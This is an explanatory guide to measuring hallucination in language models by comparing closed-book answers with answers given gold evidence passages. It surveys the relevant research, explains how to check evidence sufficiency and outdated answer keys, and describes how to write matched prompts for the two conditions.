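# Grounded versus closed-book answering as a test of hallucination in language models

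## What the two conditions measure

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they give fluent answers that are false or that their source material doesn't support. One way to study this is to ask a model the same questions under two conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model gets only the question, with no passage, search engine or other tool. In the grounded condition, it also gets gold evidence, a passage the testers chose in advance because they believe it contains the answer. Comparing the two sets of answers helps separate mistakes in using a source from gaps in what the model remembers from its training.

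In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) asked T5, a Google language model, what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. T5 had no text to consult and answered "confetti". The reference answer, the one the answer key accepts, is "warmth". T5 failed to produce the right word from memory, and it then guessed instead of admitting ignorance, partly because its training had taught it to produce an answer every time. A reply that admits ignorance is an abstention, and it is often the best reply available in the closed-book condition.

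If the model is given a passage stating that the ghost sprinkles warmth and still answers "confetti", poor memory no longer explains the mistake. The model may have missed or misread the relevant sentence, or an association between Christmas and confetti may have outweighed it. In each case the model failed to use the source correctly, and teaching it more about Dickens would be a poor way to fix the problem.

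### Two senses of hallucination

Both mistakes are called hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers used it similarly, for anything in a summary that the document did not support. As models grew more capable, the word also came to mean a fluent but false statement about the world.

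An answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

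They propose that every test should name its reference world, the body of facts used to judge an answer. Let x be the input, y the output and C(y) the set of factual claims in y. Let W be the reference world and P the rule that settles conflicts between sources. A truth function T labels each claim true, false or unknown, and y hallucinates exactly when T<sub>W,P</sub>(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y). In the closed-book condition, W is the real world, and the model sees none of it. In the grounded condition, the tester can choose W. The Holmes reply is a hallucination if W is the passage and P lets the passage override other sources, but not if W is the real world.

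For short answers, two plainer words are enough. An answer is correct if it agrees with the reference answer, whatever its origin. It is supported, or faithful, if it follows from the passage supplied, whether or not the passage is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, built a set of guidelines for human annotators around support alone, under the name "Attributable to Identified Sources". An answer can have either property without the other, as some invented passages for the Dickens question show:

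| Combination | What the passage contains | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | The ghost sprinkles warmth from his torch | Warmth |
| Correct but unsupported | A description of the ghost's robe and torch, with nothing about what he sprinkles | Warmth |
| Incorrect but supported | A misprint: the ghost sprinkles wax from his torch | Wax |
| Incorrect and unsupported | The ghost sprinkles warmth from his torch | Confetti |

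The mixed cases occur in practice. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, but the article did not contain the year, so the model must have drawn on its training. The same summary named the candidate as "Zac Goldwin", a nonexistent Conservative MP, which is both incorrect and unsupported by the article.

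*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes faulty evidence in a test on Mexican financial regulation. For several questions about interest rates, the passages were rate notices from the wrong date, so models that reported them faithfully were marked wrong. The answer key also contained an outdated tax amount. The passage gave the newer figure, and all four models tested at the time repeated it and were marked wrong. A "correct" answer is therefore one that agrees with the key, which is usually right but has to be checked.

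### Parametric knowledge and gold evidence

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone (the weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts). The closed-book condition samples this knowledge, but a failure to answer correctly does not prove that the fact is absent from the weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

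To see how common this is, they took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and showed 13 models the original text, cut off just before the answer. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply the missing piece, or answer a direct question placed after the same text, in more than half of its gradable attempts. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. To count as recalling a fact, a model had to answer four versions of the question, two of them reversed like the Boardwalk one, which is harder than answering a single closed-book question. Still, some closed-book misses are facts the model could have recalled if the question had been worded differently or it had been given time to reason.

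Gold evidence, a passage that someone has picked, should similarly be distinguished from a passage that a search has returned. Many systems that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component retrieves passages and the model answers from them. When such a system gives a wrong answer, the search may have failed, or the model may have answered wrongly from a good passage. Gold evidence removes search failure from the test.

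In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) gave BERT, an early language model, fill-in-the-blank statements in three versions: alone, with the first paragraph that a search engine returned, and with a Wikipedia snippet already matched to the fact. On people's dates of birth, BERT was right 1.4% of the time with no context, 43.1% with the retrieved paragraph and 98.1% with the matched snippet. The averages across all types of fact were 30.5%, 42.8% and 63.6%. For dates of birth, the errors with the retrieved paragraph came mostly from the search, which often returned a paragraph without the answer, so the 43.1% score alone understates how well BERT reads dates.

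### Where the comparison came from

The grounded condition comes from reading comprehension tests, in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. Lynette Hirschman and colleagues described a system for such tests in 1999. Researchers built much larger collections once they needed data to train neural networks. In 2015, Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues built one from more than a million CNN and Daily Mail articles. They replaced the names with anonymous markers because a system might otherwise answer without reading, using what it had learned elsewhere about the people involved.

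Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested that worry by scrambling the passages and leaving the questions intact. On a collection of children's stories with one word missing, one system filled in missing verbs correctly 55.7% of the time from the question alone, against 52.5% with the story. On the CNN articles, where names are anonymized, a different system's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 25.6%. These experiments serve the same purpose as a closed-book control, but they did not measure quite the same thing. The systems had trained on questions from the same collections, so a high score without the passage could simply mean that the answers were guessable from the questions.

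Roberts and colleagues studied answering without a passage in its own right, where it had previously served as a control. They coined the term "closed-book question answering", by analogy with an exam for which students have to memorise the material. Closed-book scores rose with model size. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, T5 scored 29.1% with 220 million parameters and 50.1% with 11 billion. They also compared their best version of T5 with a system that read the right article. On a version of Google's Natural Questions that allows several answers, T5 found 36.2% of the accepted answers, and the reading system found 51.9%. But these were two different models, so the gap reflects both the value of the article and every other difference between the systems. Petroni and colleagues avoided this problem a few months later by running one model with and without the text.

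The distinction between supported and true answers came from research on summarisation. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by machines and one by a journalist. They called a hallucination intrinsic if the summary misrepresented material in the article, and extrinsic if it added material that the article did not contain. More than 70% of each system's summaries contained at least one hallucination, but so did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had presumably not made things up. They wrote their sentences as introductions to the articles and included background that the articles themselves left out. By contrast, over 90% of the hallucinations from even the best system were false.

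*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) included both kinds of test when it scored 20 models on 15 tasks. Closed-book questions counted towards a factuality score and reading comprehension towards a faithfulness score. The two groups of questions came from different collections, so a gap between a model's two scores could reflect either harder questions or poorer memory. Asking the same questions in both conditions rules out harder questions as the explanation.

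### The HalluLens taxonomy

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, proposed stricter definitions. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, such as a document the user supplied. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. (Maynez and colleagues had defined "extrinsic" in relation to the document alone.) *HalluLens* treats factuality, meaning agreement with the world, as a separate matter, so a factual error need not be a hallucination.

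Bang and colleagues give two examples about the Olympics. In the first, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Games. By the end of 2024 this is false, because Paris has hosted the Games since, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the second, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true, but Bang and colleagues count it as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

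A closed-book accuracy score on its own doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. On 5,000 short closed-book questions drawn from Wikipedia, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to answer 4% of the time and was wrong in 45% of the answers it gave. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the time and was wrong in 27% of its answers. As a share of all the questions, GPT-4o was right on 53% and wrong on about 43%, while Llama was right on 32% and wrong on about 12%.

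The taxonomy's weak point is that outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Bang and colleagues assume that the training data included Wikipedia. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) shares their definition but objects that a claim that contradicts a Wikipedia article may still match some other text in the training data. The idea is easier to apply when researchers do the last stage of training themselves. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses a definition close to that of HalluLens and separates the general training data from the text added in the last stage. It counts a correct fact that appears only in the general data as a "finetuning hallucination".

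The two-condition test doesn't require knowledge of the training data, because it judges answers against the key and the passage. The closed-book half measures what Bang and colleagues call factuality, so the Tokyo answer would simply be wrong. In the grounded half, a supported answer is roughly one without what they call intrinsic hallucination.

### What the comparison promises and what it assumes

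Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly closed-book and 95 with the passages. The difference of 35 percentage points is the evidence gap. It suggests that most of the closed-book errors were failures of memory that a good source can correct. Better memory or better search would be unlikely to fix the remaining five errors. A second model with the same closed-book score might reach only 70 with the same passages. That model would have a problem reading the passages, which the closed-book test can't detect.

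All this assumes that the passage contains the answer. Hu and colleagues checked the evidence for 135 questions where a search had returned something that looked relevant. In 35 cases, the evidence lacked some or all of the facts needed, so they label each question with its evidence status. Choosing passages in advance should lower that figure but does not bring it to zero. Even the matched snippets that Petroni and colleagues used did not always contain the answer, though they often did.

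The comparison also assumes that the model can use the passage, which some models can barely do. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models with fully public training data. The versions with 561 million parameters answered at most about 8% of questions correctly, even when given the original passage. Larger versions did much better, but even with the passage they were more accurate on questions whose answers had also appeared in their training data. Memory still contributes in the grounded condition, and a model that already holds a fact can answer correctly without using the passage.

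## Choosing questions and checking the evidence

Before running either condition, a tester has to rule out errors that come from the test itself, such as incomplete passages and outdated answer keys. The preparation has five steps:

1. Choose questions with short answers that are hard to guess.
2. Attach a passage to each question.
3. Check that the passage contains every fact the answer needs.
4. Check that the reference answer is still right and that it matches the passage.
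5. Find out how many of the questions the models can already answer from memory.

The fifth step comes last because it requires running the models, and the earlier checks leave fewer questions to run them on.

### What annotators marked as evidence

Most testers start from an existing dataset that includes evidence. For Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, annotators read a real search query and a Wikipedia page, then marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and where possible a short answer of a few words inside it. The paragraph can serve as gold evidence and the short answer as the reference. However, the annotators saw the whole page, and a paragraph from the middle of it may be unclear on its own because it refers to its subject only as "he" or "the series".

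For HotpotQA, released in 2018, crowd workers wrote questions that mostly require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and marked the sentences that support each answer. The marked sentences show which facts the answer depends on, which helps with the third step. The questions are less suitable, because some ask only for a yes or no or for a choice between two named things. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 48.0% of a sample of HotpotQA questions correctly without a passage.

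BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering, comes closest to what the grounded condition needs. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how its experts work. An expert writes a question from their own field, searches a database of biomedical articles, and marks every snippet that answers the question fully or partly. A snippet is one or more whole, consecutive sentences. If repeated searches don't turn up enough material, the expert drops the question. Otherwise, the expert writes the answer from the snippets, not from personal experience.

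A single snippet may answer only part of a question, so a tester should supply all of the question's snippets together. Other experts might well have chosen different snippets. When second experts answered some of the same questions, they chose documents and snippets that overlapped little with the first experts' (a mean F1 score below 50%, where 100% is a perfect match), but their written answers agreed closely.

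*Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition added 280 test questions in 2026. The competition's results suggest that questions asking for a single name show the effect of evidence better than yes/no questions do. Teams had to find their own material in one phase and received the experts' selection in another. On single-name questions, the best score in the final batch was 0.409 without the experts' material and 0.576 with it, on a scale where 1 means that the right name always came first. On yes/no questions, the best score without it was at least 0.935 in every batch, which left little room for improvement. Neither phase was closed-book, since teams in the first could search the literature.

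### How much text to supply

With a snippet of a few sentences, the model has almost nothing to search through, so a wrong answer probably means that it misunderstood or ignored the text. With a full document, the model also has to find the relevant sentence. That is closer to real use, but it makes errors harder to interpret, and a long document may contain other plausible answers, such as last year's figure next to this year's. If the snippet is too short, however, it may leave out a date or name in the previous sentence that the model needs to answer the question.

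Lengthening the source text may add little of the evidence needed to answer a question. Joren and colleagues cut the source text for three question sets to 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The share of questions with enough evidence rose modestly from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens and hardly at all from 6,000 to 10,000. An article's abstract is often a good compromise because it is short and written to stand alone. BioASQ has used only abstracts since 2016.

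The tester must also decide whether to add distractors, which are passages on a related topic that don't contain the answer. Search systems often return such passages, so a score on gold evidence alone may overstate how well a model will do in practice. Joren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which unrelated text misled models, and others in which models failed to extract answers from long text. But gold evidence alone is better for the comparison with closed-book answering, because distractors make it harder to tell whether a model misread the evidence or was distracted from it. The tester can add distractors in a third condition with the same questions and measure their effect by any drop in accuracy.

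Distractors that are too easy to spot would make that third condition uninformative. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) replaced a necessary HotpotQA passage with a distractor, then used a crude word count to try to tell the altered set from the original. They scored each set by the smallest share of the question's important words found in any one of its passages. The original set scored higher in about 94% of pairs. A model could pick out the gold passage in much the same way without understanding it.

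### Relevant passages that do not answer the question

In an invented example, the question is "In what year was the designer of the Marlow Street footbridge born?" and the reference answer is 1921. The attached passage reads, "The Marlow Street footbridge opened in 1962. It replaced a wooden bridge from 1921." The passage is on topic and contains the string "1921", so a program that searches for the answer would accept it. But the passage doesn't name the designer or give anyone's year of birth. The test would therefore mark a model right for copying the wooden bridge's date and wrong for correctly replying that the passage doesn't give the answer.

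*Sufficient Context* gives a definition that avoids this problem. A question has sufficient context if and only if at least one answer is plausible given the information in the text the model receives. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. The footbridge passage is insufficient because it doesn't support any birth year.

This definition doesn't require a reference answer, unlike the usual alternative, entailment, which tests whether a particular answer follows from the text. Under this definition, a passage can be sufficient but wrong. The misprinted Dickens passage, in which the ghost sprinkles wax, would count as sufficient because a reader can get a definite answer from it. The third and fourth steps are therefore separate checks, and a passage can pass one but fail the other.

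Joren and colleagues add some rules for harder cases. A reader may combine several facts from the context but may not invent a link between them. If Bob's mother was born in New York, it doesn't follow that Bob was. Ambiguous text is insufficient unless the rest of the context resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence saying that he took a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it. Contradictory or inconclusive text is also insufficient.

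They built an automatic rater to apply the definition at scale, using a language model that reads the question and context and labels the context sufficient or insufficient. They tested several methods against human labels on 115 deliberately difficult examples. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human label 93.0% of the time when given instructions and one worked example, and 87.0% of the time without the example. Searching the context for the reference answer as a string agreed 80.9% of the time. The string search wrongly accepted some contexts, since 13% of those it accepted were insufficient, and it missed 24% of the sufficient ones. It can miss them because the answer may appear in another form. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about how many food allergens US labels must list, which a reader can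 answer by counting the nine in a table.

At 93% accuracy, the rater gets about 70 labels in every 1,000 wrong, and it may do worse on other material. It labeled the context insufficient for 55.4% of a sample from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each require two to four linked facts. That share is surprisingly high, because the sample came from the part of MuSiQue whose questions are supposed to be answerable from the passages provided. Some of those passages may be insufficient, but none of the 115 test examples came from MuSiQue, so the rater may be less accurate on long chains of facts.

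### How models respond when the evidence falls short

Joren and colleagues also gave the 115 examples to five models from 2024 and split the results by the human labels. The context was sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
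| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The three largest models were about equally accurate with sufficient context, but they failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave two wrong answers out of 63 and tended to abstain instead, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nine and abstained once. With insufficient context, Claude's share of wrong answers rose to 36.5%, but GPT-4o's hardly changed. Mixing the two kinds of question would make Claude look much worse at reading context than it is. The samples are small, so one answer changes a figure by nearly two percentage points.

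Models also gave many correct answers that the context could not support. On larger question sets labelled by the automatic rater, leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o scored 71.9% with sufficient context and still scored 59.5% with insufficient context. Memory explains much of this, but Joren and colleagues still found many such cases after removing the questions that a model could answer closed-book. Some were yes/no questions or offered a choice of two, so the model could guess correctly. In others, the context contained one of the facts needed and the model supplied the rest from memory. Sometimes the question was ambiguous and the model guessed the intended meaning, and sometimes the rater had made a mistake.

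Poor evidence can also make a model less likely to abstain. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the original study, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions for which the search had failed, and these may be harder, but the increase is so large that difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it.

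More recent work suggests that the problem persists, at least in smaller models. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0–99.3% of the questions that had insufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of those that had sufficient evidence.

Chen and colleagues also ran the rater's original prompt on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. They gave it pairs of examples, one sufficient and one not, and measured how often it rated the sufficient one higher, counting ties as half. It scored 0.784, where chance is 0.5. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier 93%, because in many pairs the insufficient example falls just short, and a yes-or-no rater often gives both examples the same label. On MuSiQue pairs where both examples contained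 the answer string, it scored 0.730. A tester using a newer model therefore still needs to check the rater's labels by hand. Chen and colleagues' own scorer, which combines three small models, averaged 0.837, but it ranks examples, so a tester would still have to choose a cut-off.

The idea is now used in products as well as in tests. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers.

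### Labelling evidence as full, partial or absent

A two-way label does not distinguish a passage with half the facts from one with none, so a three-way label is more useful for a test with a known answer key. The labeller first lists the facts that the reference answer depends on. For the footbridge question, these are who designed the bridge and when that person was born. The labeller then copies the exact words in the passage that support each fact.

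| Evidence status | Invented passage | Quoted support |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Ines Calder designed the Marlow Street footbridge. Calder was born in Leeds in 1921. | "Ines Calder designed the Marlow Street footbridge"; "Calder was born in Leeds in 1921" |
| Partial | Ines Calder designed the Marlow Street footbridge, which opened in 1962. | "Ines Calder designed the Marlow Street footbridge" |
| Absent | The Marlow Street footbridge opened in 1962. It replaced a wooden bridge from 1921. | None |

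Hu and colleagues used this method in their audit of Mexican regulatory questions. For 119 of the questions, an AI agent assigned a label and quoted its support. A second agent checked the 22 questions labeled "partial" or "absent" for support that the first might have missed, and it upheld every label. A program then confirmed that every quotation appeared in the passage, ignoring differences in spacing.

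The quotations make the labels easy to check, but the procedure has gaps. The second agent did not re-examine the "full" labels, so a mistaken one could have survived. Text matching confirms that the quoted words exist, but they may not support the answer. The agents could also see how two models had answered and whether those answers had been marked wrong, which may have encouraged them to blame wrong answers on the evidence. No human expert has checked the labels. A tester who copies the method should hide the models' answers, re-check a random sample of the "full" labels and have a subject expert review some labels of each kind.

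A labelling model may also fill gaps in a passage from its own memory, just as the tested models do. *S2G-RAG* (2026) instructs its judge to mark the context as insufficient unless the context clearly supports the answer, even if the judge could answer from memory, and to list the missing facts. *MARA* (2026) uses a prompt with three labels (sufficient, partially sufficient and insufficient) but asks for only one word in reply, which is quicker but provides no explanation to check.

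Only questions with full evidence belong in the main comparison. The others can form a separate test of abstention, and a tester may want to create more of them. Chen and colleagues warn that simple ways of creating unanswerable questions leave clues that they are unanswerable. Deleting a passage makes the input shorter, and pairing a passage with an unrelated question makes the mismatch obvious. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, counting the words shared by question and passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly (0.993, where 0.5 is chance). The same count scored only 0.573 when annotators had written the unanswerable questions for the passage.

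### Reference answers that go out of date

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took questions whose answers change over time from five popular collections and searched the web for the current answers. By July 2025, 24% of the reference answers to such questions in Natural Questions were out of date, as were 64% of those in BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions with passages. These are rough estimates, because human reviewers judged only about 90% of the search results accurate, and they apply only to the time-sensitive questions in each collection.

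An outdated passage can make a model more likely to give outdated answers. Without the BoolQ passages, the answers from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the old answer key, by 2.67 percentage points. With the passages, they agreed with the old key more often, by 12.22 points.

An outdated answer key and passage can distort the comparison between closed-book and grounded answering. Suppose both name China as the world's most populous country. A model answers "India" closed-book, which is now correct, and is marked wrong. Given the passage, it answers "China" and is marked right. The test counts this as a benefit of evidence, although the model's memory was more accurate than the passage.

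The simplest protection is to avoid questions whose answers change, or to put a date in the question ("As of January 2018, ..."). The rater prompt in *Sufficient Context* includes a date for the same reason. For fast-moving subjects, the tester can use a rule from BioASQ's work on COVID-19, where experts closed a question only if it had a full answer that they did not expect to change (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2024, *BioASQ Synergy*). A question about which vaccines were available stayed open because its answer changed radically as new ones appeared.

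Sources disagree about some answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found some sources that give Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910 and others that give August 27. If the answer key contains only one date, a model that gives the other will lose marks, so the tester should either accept both or drop the question.

### Questions that models already know

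If a model answers 95% of the questions correctly without evidence, the evidence gap cannot exceed five percentage points, however well the model reads. The gap can even be negative. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model answered 83.7% of questions about well-known people and organisations correctly from memory, about six points more than with passages from a search. With the passages, the model no longer answered eight of those questions correctly, and the search had failed for all eight. Gold evidence should prevent most such losses, but it could have raised the closed-book score by at most about 16 points.

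A single closed-book answer is weak evidence of whether a model has learned a fact, since the answer may be right by chance. *HACK* (2025) describes a better way to screen questions, using six answers to each. The model generates the first by always picking the most likely next word, and the other five by sampling with some randomness. The questions then fall into three groups: always, sometimes and never answered correctly.

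To detect whether passages mislead a model, a test must include questions that the model answers correctly without them. Screening can also bias comparisons between models. If the tester removes every question that model A answers correctly without evidence, A's closed-book score falls to nearly zero, while model B may still answer some of the remaining questions correctly. A will then appear to gain more from evidence. It is safer to screen with models outside the comparison and give every tested model the same questions.

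If too many questions are familiar to the models, the most direct solution is to replace them with questions about events after the models' training data ends. These soon become less useful, however, because the next generation of models may know the answers, and recent facts are more likely to change. Newly written questions can also be about old facts. BioASQ's experts write new questions every year, but the articles that answer them may be much older.

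Obscure facts last longer, but they are now little challenge for the strongest models. Pan and colleagues wrote 1,094 questions from web pages that a standard quality filter would have removed from training data, and tested 32 models on them closed-book. The three strongest, Kimi-K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed outright on only 2–3% of the questions, while models with fewer than 10 billion parameters failed on 41–81%. The facts may be less obscure than their origin suggests, because each question had at least two acceptable answers and each answer needed support from an authoritative public source, such as Wikipedia. Dropping the source requirement would make the questions harder but the answer key less reliable.

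Private documents, such as a company's internal reports, are much less likely to have been in the training data. The closed-book condition is still necessary, because internal reports often repeat public facts. The tester also has to write the questions, answer key and evidence labels from scratch, and outsiders can't check the results. Testing a commercial model means sending the documents to its provider. Inventing the facts avoids this confidentiality problem, but the passages may be less realistic.

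## Writing the prompts and running both conditions

Once the questions and passages are ready, the tester writes the prompts, which should differ between the two conditions only in the passage. The simplest way to ensure this is to write one template with a space for the passage and fill that space with a short placeholder in the closed-book condition.

| Part | Closed-book prompt | Grounded prompt |
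|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the question. Use the passage if it helps. If you do not know the answer, write "I don't know". Reply in one short line that begins with "Answer:". | Answer the question. Use the passage if it helps. If you do not know the answer, write "I don't know". Reply in one short line that begins with "Answer:". |
| Passage | No passage is available. | The rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. |
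| Question | At which club did the rock band Oasis play its first gig? | At which club did the rock band Oasis play its first gig? |

The closed-book prompt should keep the line "Use the passage if it helps", even though it reads slightly oddly without a passage, because deleting it would change the instructions as well as the passage. Before the run, a program should blank out the passage in each pair of prompts and confirm that the rest is identical. The test program in *In RAG We Trust?* similarly compares two prompts that should match, byte by byte. In an earlier version of that test, a coding error put a corrupted passage into what the author reported as a clean baseline.

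### Why the instructions have to match

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, describes how giving the two conditions different instructions can distort the comparison. Canedo tested six models on 125 questions, with and without facts from a knowledge graph, a database of short statements such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". At first, the models had to use only the facts when they received them, but could answer from memory when they didn't. On questions that required three linked facts, supplying the facts seemed to lower the score by 0.082 on a 0-to-1 scale. When both conditions had the strict instruction, the facts raised the score by 0.268, and Canedo retracted the original finding.

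The matched instruction must also make sense in both conditions. When the models were told to use only the supplied facts but were given none, they scored 0.035, compared with 0.299 when they could use their own knowledge. The lower score reflects how well they followed the instruction rather than what they remembered, so using it as the closed-book score would greatly exaggerate the evidence gap. The template above therefore uses the wording "use the passage if it helps", which lets the model use its memory in both conditions.

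### Choosing the instructions

The instruction "Answer only from the passage" is still useful in a separate grounded run to test whether a model can keep to a source. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical version, in which the model must answer from the supplied text or reply "I don't know".

The strict instruction can reduce accuracy even with a good passage. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions that included the option "Insufficient information". With a passage that stated the answer and no guidance on how to use it, the models chose correctly 98.7% of the time. When the prompt told them to use only applicable text and abstain if it was missing or conflicting, accuracy fell to 91.3%. Each passage was a single claim, so the models are unlikely to have had trouble reading it. However, the strict prompt changed several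 things at once. The models also had at most 32 billion parameters and did not reason before answering.

The effect was much larger when the passage gave a true fact about the wrong year, place or person. On questions that the models had answered correctly closed-book, correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% under the strict instruction, and abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. The models were mostly following the instruction, but a tester who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the passages had confused them.

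The tester must also choose whether to instruct the model to "always answer" or to "say if you do not know". Requiring an answer shows what the model can produce, including lucky guesses, but the answers it gives when allowed to abstain matter more in a test of hallucination.

Giving models the option to abstain can change their accuracy considerably. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an option to true/false logic questions, and the accuracy of three models fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. When the models had to answer the questions they had abstained on, they got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions made little difference. Results may differ for short factual questions, but the true/false result shows that a model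 may abstain even when it can answer correctly.

Models also differ in how readily they follow an instruction to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of three models on 100 questions without evidence, all of which called for abstention. None of the models abstained without the instruction. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on 62.

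The abstention policy has to be the same in both conditions, as an invented case shows. Two models answer 100 questions. Model A ignores the passages, while model B gets 20 more questions right with them. Each model withholds 20 correct answers when the prompt allows it to say it doesn't know.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Closed-book, must answer | Closed-book, may abstain | Grounded, must answer | Grounded, may abstain |
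|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 |

Suppose model A doesn't use the passages, and the tester lets it abstain closed-book but requires it to answer when it has the passage. Its score rises from 40 to 60, so the passages appear to add 20 points. If the tester does the reverse with model B, which really does gain 20 points from the passages, model B scores 60 both times and the test doesn't show the gain.

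Error counts can mislead in the same way. If model A gives 40 wrong answers when it must answer and 10 when it may abstain, with or without the passages, then letting it abstain only in the grounded condition makes the passages appear to prevent 30 hallucinations.

A sensible default is to allow abstention in both conditions, however the tester later scores it. Running both conditions again with an instruction to always answer shows how many questions the model abstained on but could have answered correctly. With real models, the gap between grounded and closed-book results may differ between the two pairs of runs, because a passage that states the answer also removes a reason to abstain, which is a real effect of the evidence.

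### Settings to hold fixed

The answer format matters because a marking program may read one format better than another. Canedo's strict prompt required a line beginning with "Answer:", while the permissive prompt allowed free text. Canedo tried to measure how much the strict instruction lowered scores when the right facts were present. With a backup method for reading free text, the strict instruction lowered scores by 0.045. Without it, the instruction appeared to raise them by 0.039. Both results were statistically significant but pointed in opposite directions, so Canedo reported the effect as unmeasurable.

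If the prompt includes worked examples, their questions and answers should be the same in both conditions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model of that name, describes a test that used the same four question-and-answer pairs throughout and added documents to them only in the condition with context. This way, the examples include documents only when the question that follows does.

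Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, should also be the same in both conditions. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts they can't produce directly, so extra effort in one condition would change the score by itself. The temperature and token limit must match too. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. The token limit caps the length of the reply.

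The tester should switch off web search and all other tools in both conditions and send each question in a new conversation. Otherwise, the model might still have the passage from the grounded condition available when it answers closed-book.

### Extra arms worth running

An arm is one version of the test, run on the same questions as the others. Three arms in addition to the basic two help explain an evidence gap.

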